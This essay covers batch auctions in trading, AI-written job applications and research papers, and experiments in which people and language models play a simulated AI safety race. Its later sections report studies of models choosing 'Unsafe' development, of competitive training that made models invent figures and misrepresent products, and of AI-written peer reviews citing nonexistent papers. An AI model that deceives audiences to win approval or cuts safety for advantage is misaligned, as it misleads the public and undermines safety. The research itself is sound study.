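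No large exchange has embraced the reform, which fits the model, but exchanges might also hold back because they doubt that batch auctions work better. If the model is right, a regulator could encourage batch auctions without imposing them on everyone, either by giving the first exchange to adopt them a short period of protection from imitators or by reducing the cost of entering the market. In 2014 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, said she was wary of prescribing a trading speed but open to exchanges trying batch auctions themselves.

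Batch auctions are meant to remove front-running, but whoever sets the rules can undermine them. Many blockchains, for example, process transactions in batches, with a "block builder" who chooses the order within each batch and can profit from that choice. Aldridge describes the result as an institutionalised form of front-running.

### Speed bumps, batch auctions and the position in 2026

The American exchange IEX instead uses a speed bump that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Delaying every message equally would leave the order of arrival unchanged, so to prevent sniping, a speed bump has to let something through sooner, such as a liquidity provider's cancellation. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates the better-informed traders on the faster one.

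European venues have run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading for years, though not mainly to stop sniping. The auctions grew after the European Union capped "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden, but FESE (2019), the federation of European exchanges, put their market share at about 2%. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed the auctions that year and found that 99.9% of orders in them were pegged to prices set elsewhere. They therefore provide little evidence of how a market would work if prices had to be set in batch auctions.

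Taiwan offers a better test, and the result counts against batching. Its stock exchange ran batch auctions for years and switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge reports that liquidity and price efficiency then improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, though individual investors in the smaller stocks lost more and faster traders took more of the gains. The improvement probably came from reducing delay, since news that arrived just after one auction couldn't affect the price until the next. But Taiwan's auctions were about five seconds apart, fifty times the tenth of a second that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest. At their interval, an order would wait a twentieth of a second on average.

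Nobody has settled the best interval between auctions. Long intervals let prices go stale, and very short ones bring back part of the race. In a simulation by Aldridge, traders as a group did 52% better on an ordinary exchange than in a batch auction, mainly because an auction makes even urgent traders wait. But *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) cites a study of data from the exchange group Euronext that found auctions often outperform continuous order books.

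The continuous order book remains the standard worldwide, but its share of European trading is shrinking. Continuous trading on the main regulated exchanges fell from about 35% of turnover in 2022 to 27% in 2025, according to the investors' federation Better Finance (2026). ESMA (2026) reports that some of that business went to batch auctions, closing auctions, and firms that fill clients' orders from their own holdings. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) notes that a few venues, notably Cboe's, dominate batch trading.

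U.S. regulators are reconsidering rules that would help a new kind of exchange get started. One of these, the Order Protection Rule, forbids an exchange to carry out a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Budish, Lee and Shim predict that a single exchange adopting batch auctions would win business, but they assume that traders can easily find and reach the best price on any exchange, which the rule helps ensure. In June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026), and changes could come in early 2027 (Lyudvig, *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, 2026). Without the rule, brokers would have more freedom to pass over an exchange with better prices, and the first exchange to try batch auctions could find it harder to attract orders.

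## Job applications and research papers written with AI

Employers and scientific journals have long used the effort that applicants and authors put in as a rough guide to which candidates and papers are good. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of that work at almost no cost. Employers and journals therefore stand to lose more than investors would if speed became worthless on an exchange, because investors learn nothing they need to know from a trader's fast cable.

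### What a cover letter reveals

A cover letter can help an employer choose between applicants even when the job involves no writing. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Suppose a job is worth $100 to whoever gets it, and a letter tailored to the posting raises an applicant's chances by 4 percentage points, so the letter is worth $4. A strong programmer sees quickly what the job needs and writes the letter in $2 worth of time, while a weak one would need $6 worth. Only the strong programmer writes one, so a tailored letter is evidence of ability, which economists call a signal.

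If AI writes a tailored letter for 10 cents, both programmers send one and the employer can't tell them apart. Neither can safely go back to a generic letter, because it would now look careless. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that candidates also need to signal their interest in a job, and AI weakens that signal too. Someone who spent an evening on a letter probably wanted that particular job.

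Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether letters had worked this way. Their data came from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. The sample covered about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the posting. Click records showed how long each worker spent on a proposal, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

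Before ChatGPT was released, scoring one standard deviation higher on how well a proposal was tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired on a freelancing site as much as cutting their bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Higher-scoring proposals took more time to write, and workers who put in more time were more likely to complete the job. After the release, employers would pay much less for a tailored proposal, and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time.

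To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability from the price and effort that worker had chosen, and estimated how much employers would pay for ability. They then simulated the market without proposals, so that workers competed on price and employers could tell them apart only by their public profiles. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they lost work once price counted for more. Profiles were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Wages fell by 5%. Employers were very slightly better off, because they hired less able people but paid them less.

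That result comes from a simulation of a market in which letters reveal nothing and everything else stays at its earlier level. In the real market, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after, but employers still filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and workers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site's AI tool and found that access to it improved workers' chances of a reply from the employer and improved weaker writers' letters the most. Letters became less informative overall, and employers gave more weight to past work on the platform. The study found no evidence of a change in overall hiring or wages over six months.

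There is good evidence that cover letters became less informative, but the claim that employers now hire worse people rests mostly on a model's prediction. Data from Upwork, a rival platform, partly fit that prediction. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that workers' skills and experience mattered less to who got hired, and price mattered more, after ChatGPT's release in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. But clients might also care less about skill because AI now does more of the job. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters without winning them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that have little effect on who gets interviewed.

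### Hiring in 2026

Recruiters now handle about 291 applications for each hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby cited in Walker's *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (2026). Someone who used to send 20 applications would have to send 58 to keep the same odds of an offer. AI can't account for all of the increase, because the comparison starts almost two years before ChatGPT's release and many job sites let people apply with one click.

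Employers have responded with more screening. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 52% used AI interviews and 57% had added another interview with a person. Greenhouse also reported that only 3% of applications lead to any interview. Nine in ten employers believed they had turned away real candidates because they suspected an application was fake or AI-generated. Greenhouse concludes that employers need AI interviews, which suits its business, but the complaints about volume match Ashby's figures.

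Candidates adapt in turn. In another Greenhouse survey that Walker cites, 63% of American applicants had faced an AI interviewer and 38% had withdrawn from a hiring process because of one. The survey doesn't show who withdrew, but if they were the people with other offers, employers are losing the candidates they most want. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) describes young job seekers who rewrite their CVs for fear of sounding like AI. A CV that seems to be written without AI is probably no better a guide to whether they can do the job.

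### More papers from each author

Scientists compete for posts and grants partly through the papers they write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three preprint servers, sites where researchers share work before peer review. They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by an OpenAI model. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper the detector flagged, then compared each user's output before and after that point with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

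| Server | Main fields | Rise in output | Likely native English speakers | Asian names, Asian institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 36% | 24% | 43% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 53% | – | 89% |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 60% | 46% | 89% |

Names and addresses are a rough indicator of someone's first language, but the pattern makes sense if AI most helps the people who find writing in English hardest. AI users also cited more books and more recent work.

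The study does not establish that AI caused the rise. An author who posts ten papers has more chances to set off the detector than one who posts two, so a productive spell can look like an effect of AI. The detector also misses people who heavily edit the AI's text. The data end in mid-2024, and models have become far more capable since.

Polished prose is no longer a sign of a good paper. Among papers that showed no trace of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on an author's reputation and university, which would undo some of the gains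 second-language writers have made.

An increase in the number of papers does not necessarily mean that the science has changed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of language, range of topics and structure in about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, across five broad disciplines.

### Too few reviewers

ICLR received about 60,000 papers for its 2027 conference, more than in all its previous years combined, Hiemstra (2026) reported on social media. That is eight times the 2024 figure. If every author had become 60% more productive, the highest of Kusumegi and colleagues' three average increases, submissions would have reached only about 11,600. Stronger AI models, a growing field and newcomers must account for the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

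Newcomers strain the system most, because they submit papers but aren't yet qualified to review any. ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author qualified to review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language technology conferences, received 10,518 submissions in January 2026 and 17,087 in May. Over the same months, its pool of reviewers grew by only 23%, and the number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rose from 1,415 to 1,424. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) blamed the strain on an excess of "good-faith, properly formatted research papers" and called it a luxury problem. By September the organisers were also reporting spam.

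One journal returned a paper unread because it had run out of reviewers. Turner (2026) quotes the editors' letter in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* and says a serious-looking article now takes effectively no effort to produce.

Reviewers can also save time with AI. After complaints about AI-written papers and poor AI-written reviews, ICLR (2025) reminded everyone that they must disclose AI use and are responsible for the results. It enforced these rules largely by flagging reviews that an AI had probably written and papers that cited nonexistent publications, according to ICLR (2026).

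It's still unclear how much harm AI reviewing does. A University of Auckland study collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test of consistency, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a reviewer who gave every paper a six would pass. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 24,661 submissions in 2026 and used different policies on AI in reviewing. A study found that scores differed by just 0.002 points between the policies, according to Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*. Either reviewers ignored the rules or AI help had little effect on scores.

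### A prisoner's dilemma or a broken signal

Each applicant does better by using AI, whatever the others do. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that every player would be better off if nobody used it than if everybody did, and Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that some would not be. The best freelancers would get more work if everyone wrote their own proposals, but the weakest get more when employers can't learn anything from proposals. For the weakest, the game looks more like deadlock, and they would have no reason to join a pact against AI even if somebody could enforce it. Writing letters without AI also took hours that produced nothing else, but in the simulation freelancers as a group still lost 4% after saving that effort.

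Sending more applications is closer to a true prisoner's dilemma. If everyone sends three times as many, nobody's odds improve and everyone waits longer for an answer. Walker quotes an executive at the job site Indeed who says it now takes almost 25% longer to fill a job than before the pandemic. The extra applications take little effort to send, and most of the burden falls on recruiters and on good candidates whose applications nobody reads.

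In academic publishing, authors also review each other's papers, so they all draw on the same limited supply of reviewing time. An author who submits one more paper gets all the credit for it, while several colleagues have to read it. Submitting more benefits each author whatever the others do, but when everyone does it, reviews become hastier and arrive later. Still, a sound paper has some value even if every rival writes one too, unlike a faster trading cable.

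Conferences can use AI to make papers more useful to readers. ICLR gave its authors free feedback on their drafts from a Google AI tool, so that all of them could use a capable model. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier trial at ICML, 35% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. If every paper improves equally, no author gains an advantage over the others, but readers get papers with fewer mistakes.

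The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is also formally raising its standard. It used to require, roughly, that a paper go beyond a typical class project. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) says that anything a few generic prompts could produce will now count as a class project, and that the editors will expect much more ambitious work than they did a year or two ago. Authors who don't use AI will have to meet the same standard.

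### Caps, fees, lotteries and tests

Batch auctions could end the speed race in trading by removing the advantage of being faster. That approach doesn't carry over to hiring, because employers still need to know which applicants are good. A remedy for AI-written applications and papers has to reduce their volume or restore the information they used to give about quality, and few remedies do both.

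Disclosure rules are replacing outright bans on AI text. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors declare it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Disclosure clarifies who is responsible for a paper but doesn't reduce the number of papers. arXiv announced a more restrictive policy in October 2025, under which its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere.

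Many venues now cap submissions. ICLR allows each author 20 papers, of which only one may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors, and it rejects the excess at random. JPART, a public administration journal, allows three a year. But few people write 20 papers for one conference. Of ACL Rolling Review's May submissions, 38% came without a qualified reviewer. Most authors on those papers had submitted only one, so a cap of 20 would hardly have affected them. Caps can also favour lone authors. Shah notes in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* that most caps count each paper in full against every coauthor's limit. Five qualified researchers could send ICLR 100 papers if each worked alone, but only 20 if they wrote everything together.

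An application fee discourages the people who think they have the least chance of getting the job. Suppose a job is worth $2,000 more to an applicant than the next best option. Applying is worth $40 to a candidate with a 2% chance and $2 to one with a 0.1% chance, so a $5 fee deters only the second. This restores some of the lost signal, even though everyone pays the same fee. But a hundred applications would then cost $500, which many unemployed people can't afford. Employers could also collect fees for jobs they never meant to fill, and Walker reports Greenhouse's estimate that 18–22% of postings are already for such jobs.

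ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires reviewing labour instead of money. Since October 2026, each paper has needed a qualified reviewer or chair, who can count towards at most two papers and may have to write up to ten reviews. This provides what the system lacks, and a rich laboratory can't simply buy an exemption. A non-author can serve on the authors' behalf but must vouch for the paper. Newcomers who know nobody suitable enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

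A lottery treats unknown authors fairly, and polishing a paper doesn't improve its chances. But a lottery also rejects good papers as often as bad ones, and anyone who enters twice nearly doubles their chances. It therefore needs a limit on how many papers each author can submit. ACL Rolling Review has a limit of 20 papers per author, with no more than five as first author.

Live tests can restore the gap in effort that made letters informative, because people who understand their work can easily answer questions about it. TMLR reports that one of its editors invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions. Because the sample included only papers headed for rejection, it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. From January 2027, the journal will require some authors to pass an interview with an automated system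 before review. Authors could try to use another AI to answer the questions. In-person interviews would make that harder, but half an hour for each of ICLR's 60,000 papers would take 30,000 hours.

Verified work is probably the most informative substitute, since it shows what someone has done. Employers on Freelancer.com already rely more on workers' records on the site. But 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job there, so they had no record to show. A short paid trial would give them a way in, though the employer would have to watch them work or accept that AI may have done it. In science, TMLR suggests laboratory experiments, studies registered in advance and tools that the public can use. Experiments are hard to fake, but they favour groups with money. In mathematics, computer-checkable proofs avoid that problem because anyone can verify one cheaply,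 whoever or whatever wrote it.

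## An AI race played in the laboratory by people and by language models

Economists can study the records that exchanges and job sites keep, but AI companies don't publish how often they skip a safety check to save time, so researchers have built simplified races. They set the payoffs, predict which behaviour will spread, and have people or language models play.

### Near and distant prizes

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model on which the later experiments are based. Two companies race to dominate a field of AI by completing a fixed number of development steps. In each round, a company works either safely, which costs extra and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafely, which avoids that cost and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. Every round brings a small benefit, and the company that finishes first wins a large prize. But a company that always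 works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that risk.

A hundred companies race in pairs and tend to copy those that earn more. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit for tat.

Suppose the prize is so near that the small benefits hardly matter. Count earnings per round, so that finishing sooner counts as earning more, and let the prize be worth 1 per round at safe speed. Two safe companies then earn 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones earn s(1 − p)/2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns s(1 − p) and the other earns nothing. Both therefore do better under mutual safety when

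p > 1 − 1/s.

But safe behaviour tends to spread only if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires 1/2 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Ranking the four payoffs at each level of risk shows which game the companies are in:

| Risk of a setback | Game | Better for both companies | What spreads |
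|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33–67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| 67–78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that when the prize is near, regulation helps only if the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below that range it would hold back racing that benefits all the racing companies, and above it the companies choose safety anyway. The model leaves out people outside the race, and counting any harm to them would make safety better overall at a lower level of risk.

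Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. A conditionally safe company falls behind in the first round, and a rival that never slows down keeps its lead to the finish. In a long race, the prize matters much less. A prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million, compared with a benefit of 4 from each round. A conditionally safe company that meets an unsafe one then loses only one round of many, while two conditionally safe companies stay safe throughout. Conditional safety works best when monitoring is weak. If inspectors catch most unsafe work, a company does better to stay safe whatever its rival does.

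More competitors make safety harder to sustain in a short race, because one unsafe company is enough to beat all the safe ones. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) warn that advertising human-level AI as imminent might speed up the race and reduce precautions. The later journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that people can start a race by believing they are already in one.

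### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people completed a version of this race online for money. Each represented a company competing with one other participant for "technological supremacy" and could see the rival's last choice, position and accumulated risk.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

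Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, losing all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing those points.

A single round of this game is a deadlock, because two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Over a whole race, the risk of a setback can reverse this. Two players who always play Safe expect 59 points each. Two who always play Unsafe expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%.

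Even at 90%, though, the choice of whether to make one Unsafe move is a prisoner's dilemma. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who makes one Unsafe move wins by half a step and takes only a 10% risk. That player expects 99 points on average, and the rival expects about 9. If both players make one Unsafe move, they tie, just as they would if both stayed Safe, but they expect 54 points each instead of 59.

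The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected safer play at 90%. They had also expected each person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

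The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The level of risk had no significant effect once nationality and other characteristics were taken into account.

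The other findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, done after the planned tests had failed. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move in the same round raised the log-odds of switching to Unsafe by 0.607 (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The estimate falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, so some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs that were more reckless throughout.

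The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, with each step of lead reducing the log-odds by 0.296 (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for players' first-round choices, the reduction is 0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). The pattern reverses after a player's own Unsafe move, when players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence on falling behind.

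The experiment also cannot show how much competition contributed to Unsafe play. Every player had a rival, and choosing Unsafe paid more in every round even without the prize. A comparison group playing alone for the same payoffs would have helped separate the effect of competition from that of the higher payoff.

### A model fitted afterwards

Many participants began with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. None of the three strategies in the older model does this, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. When players strongly favour whatever earns more, the new model predicts that the always-unsafe strategy will dominate at a maximum risk of 10%, the new strategy at 60%, and the conditionally safe one at 90%.

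The last result occurs because a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind a rival who always plays Unsafe, and so loses the race but never faces a setback. Over nine rounds at the 90% maximum, this player keeps 16.6 points for certain, while the winner expects only 11.8.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, rebuilt the model and found that it predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. People actually played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model matches these figures only when a lot of random behaviour is added, which would bring any prediction closer to one half. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people were using these four strategies.

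### Language models in the race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4 nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%.

The models also responded very differently to the level of risk. For five of them, Pham and colleagues give rates at each level, based on ten races apiece:

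| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 went furthest, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

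GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to the human one, but the average doesn't show how much people varied. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. A rival's last move best predicted the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it hardly mattered for GPT-5 nano.

Instructions affected some models' play far more than the risk itself did. Pham and colleagues had models play an executive described as anything from very cautious to very keen on risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that uses such a model to advise on strategy might therefore get advice that reflects the attitude to risk it wrote into the prompt.

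Pham and colleagues extended the race to three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't clearly support the prediction that more rivals mean less safety, but the test is weak because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round.

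GPT-5 nano seemed to take more risks when behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When its instructions described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. This may be because players who often choose Unsafe get ahead, rather than because being ahead encourages risk. The same ambiguity affects the human data.

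It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The newer models may do much better, but they could make sensible-looking choices without having worked out the payoffs.

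### Dilemmas told as stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested models on 1,535 one-off decisions instead of a repeated race. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into short stories with the payoffs of a known game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice. Fifteen models recommended a course of action for each side. Together they reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time. Results for three of the games, with four of the models, show how much the answers varied:

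| Best joint outcome reached | Average of 15 models | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% | 20% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 54% |

In theory, cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more in the stag hunts, as expected, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated less. Going it alone may have looked like the prudent choice in those stories. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may answer differently.

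The way the game was presented also affected how models played. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken. When they gave models only the payoffs, models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A model may therefore cooperate in a story about autonomous weapons but defect when the same decision is presented as a table of numbers.

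Cobben and colleagues also tested six models on versions of the stories with institutions added. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side improved joint outcomes most. Messages and contracts helped slightly overall. In chicken, however, models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve, and head-on crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. A remedy for a prisoner's dilemma can therefore do harm if the parties are playing chicken.

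### From players to companies and states

These games can show that a mechanism is possible. Strangers with no grudge or ideology often responded to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, so a race can happen without hostility or unusually reckless people. Games are also an inexpensive way to try out remedies before governments rely on them. We can't use them to estimate how often an AI company would cut a safety test, because the situations differ too much.

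The prize in the human experiment was £2. An executive competing for billions might be more careful or more desperate than someone risking a small bonus. The labels may also have affected people's choices. Some might avoid a button marked "UNSAFE" out of decency, while talk of "technological supremacy" could push others to race, much as the name "Wall Street Game" reduced cooperation in the earlier experiment.

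The experiment's most serious limitation is that a setback never hurt the loser or anyone outside the race. A company that can pass part of the damage on to the public has less reason for caution than these players had. Coming second would also not protect a state or company from a shared catastrophe. If the winner's setback wiped out the loser's points too, the conditionally safe player who keeps 16.6 points at the maximum risk of 90% would expect fewer than 2.

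Players could also see what their rival had just done. AI companies can see when a competitor releases a model, but they see much less of the testing that came before. They might mistake a fast, careful rival for a reckless one and cut their own tests in response. Researchers could check for this by showing players a rival's position but hiding whether the rival had played Safe or Unsafe.

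## AI agents that compete, collude and cooperate

In the laboratory races, language models only had to choose between Safe and Unsafe. Companies also use these models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing advertisements, fixing software or setting prices with little supervision. Both competition and cooperation between agents can hurt the public.

### Training a model to win over an audience

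*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to beat a competitor makes it less honest. The title borrows "Moloch" from Alexander's essay. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for American political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

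GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters. The model in training wrote two pitches for the same product, and each character picked one and explained why. El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitch. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. After training, the trained and original models wrote competing messages about new products, candidates and articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms.

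Training usually helped the models win over the audience. The best of the trained models won about 56% of the audience's choices in sales, 55% in elections and 58% on social media, compared with the 50% expected in an even contest. Harmful content also increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The table shows the increases that El and Zou highlight and the one combination in which harmful content decreased.

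| Type of harm | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

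The relative changes look much larger than the absolute ones. The 14% rise in misrepresentation, for example, is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The rise may also be noise, because GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and two of the three checks gave the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training.

El and Zou's summary also pairs results from different models. The 4.9-point gain in vote share came from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in election disinformation reported with it came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. A commenter on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) mocked the "spurious precision" of such figures.

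"Disinformation" here means any figure that does not appear in the source. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. A false claim without numbers would not count.

The simulated audience is also open to question, because its members included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the characters with plain demographic profiles, populist language and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In a test with 38 real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 choices. That test doesn't show whether false claims persuaded them, and El and Zou note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication.

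The best evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest comes from Qwen's social media posts. Invented figures nearly tripled after the training, and all three checks gave very similar results. With the demographic audience, the same training raised invented figures by 77%. But the same method made Llama invent fewer figures, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

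A seller whose rival trains such a model has a reason to do the same. When two trained models competed, one from each version of the training, they split the sales to within half a percentage point of evenly. This is a positional race. The sellers end up where they started, except that they have paid for the training, and buyers read whatever extra falsehoods it produced.

Giving agents almost perfect goals would not always prevent this. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that each supply half of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality. If they tie, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both choose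 0 and get 2. With enough levels of quality, even a tiny bonus has this effect.

### Cheating that spreads by example

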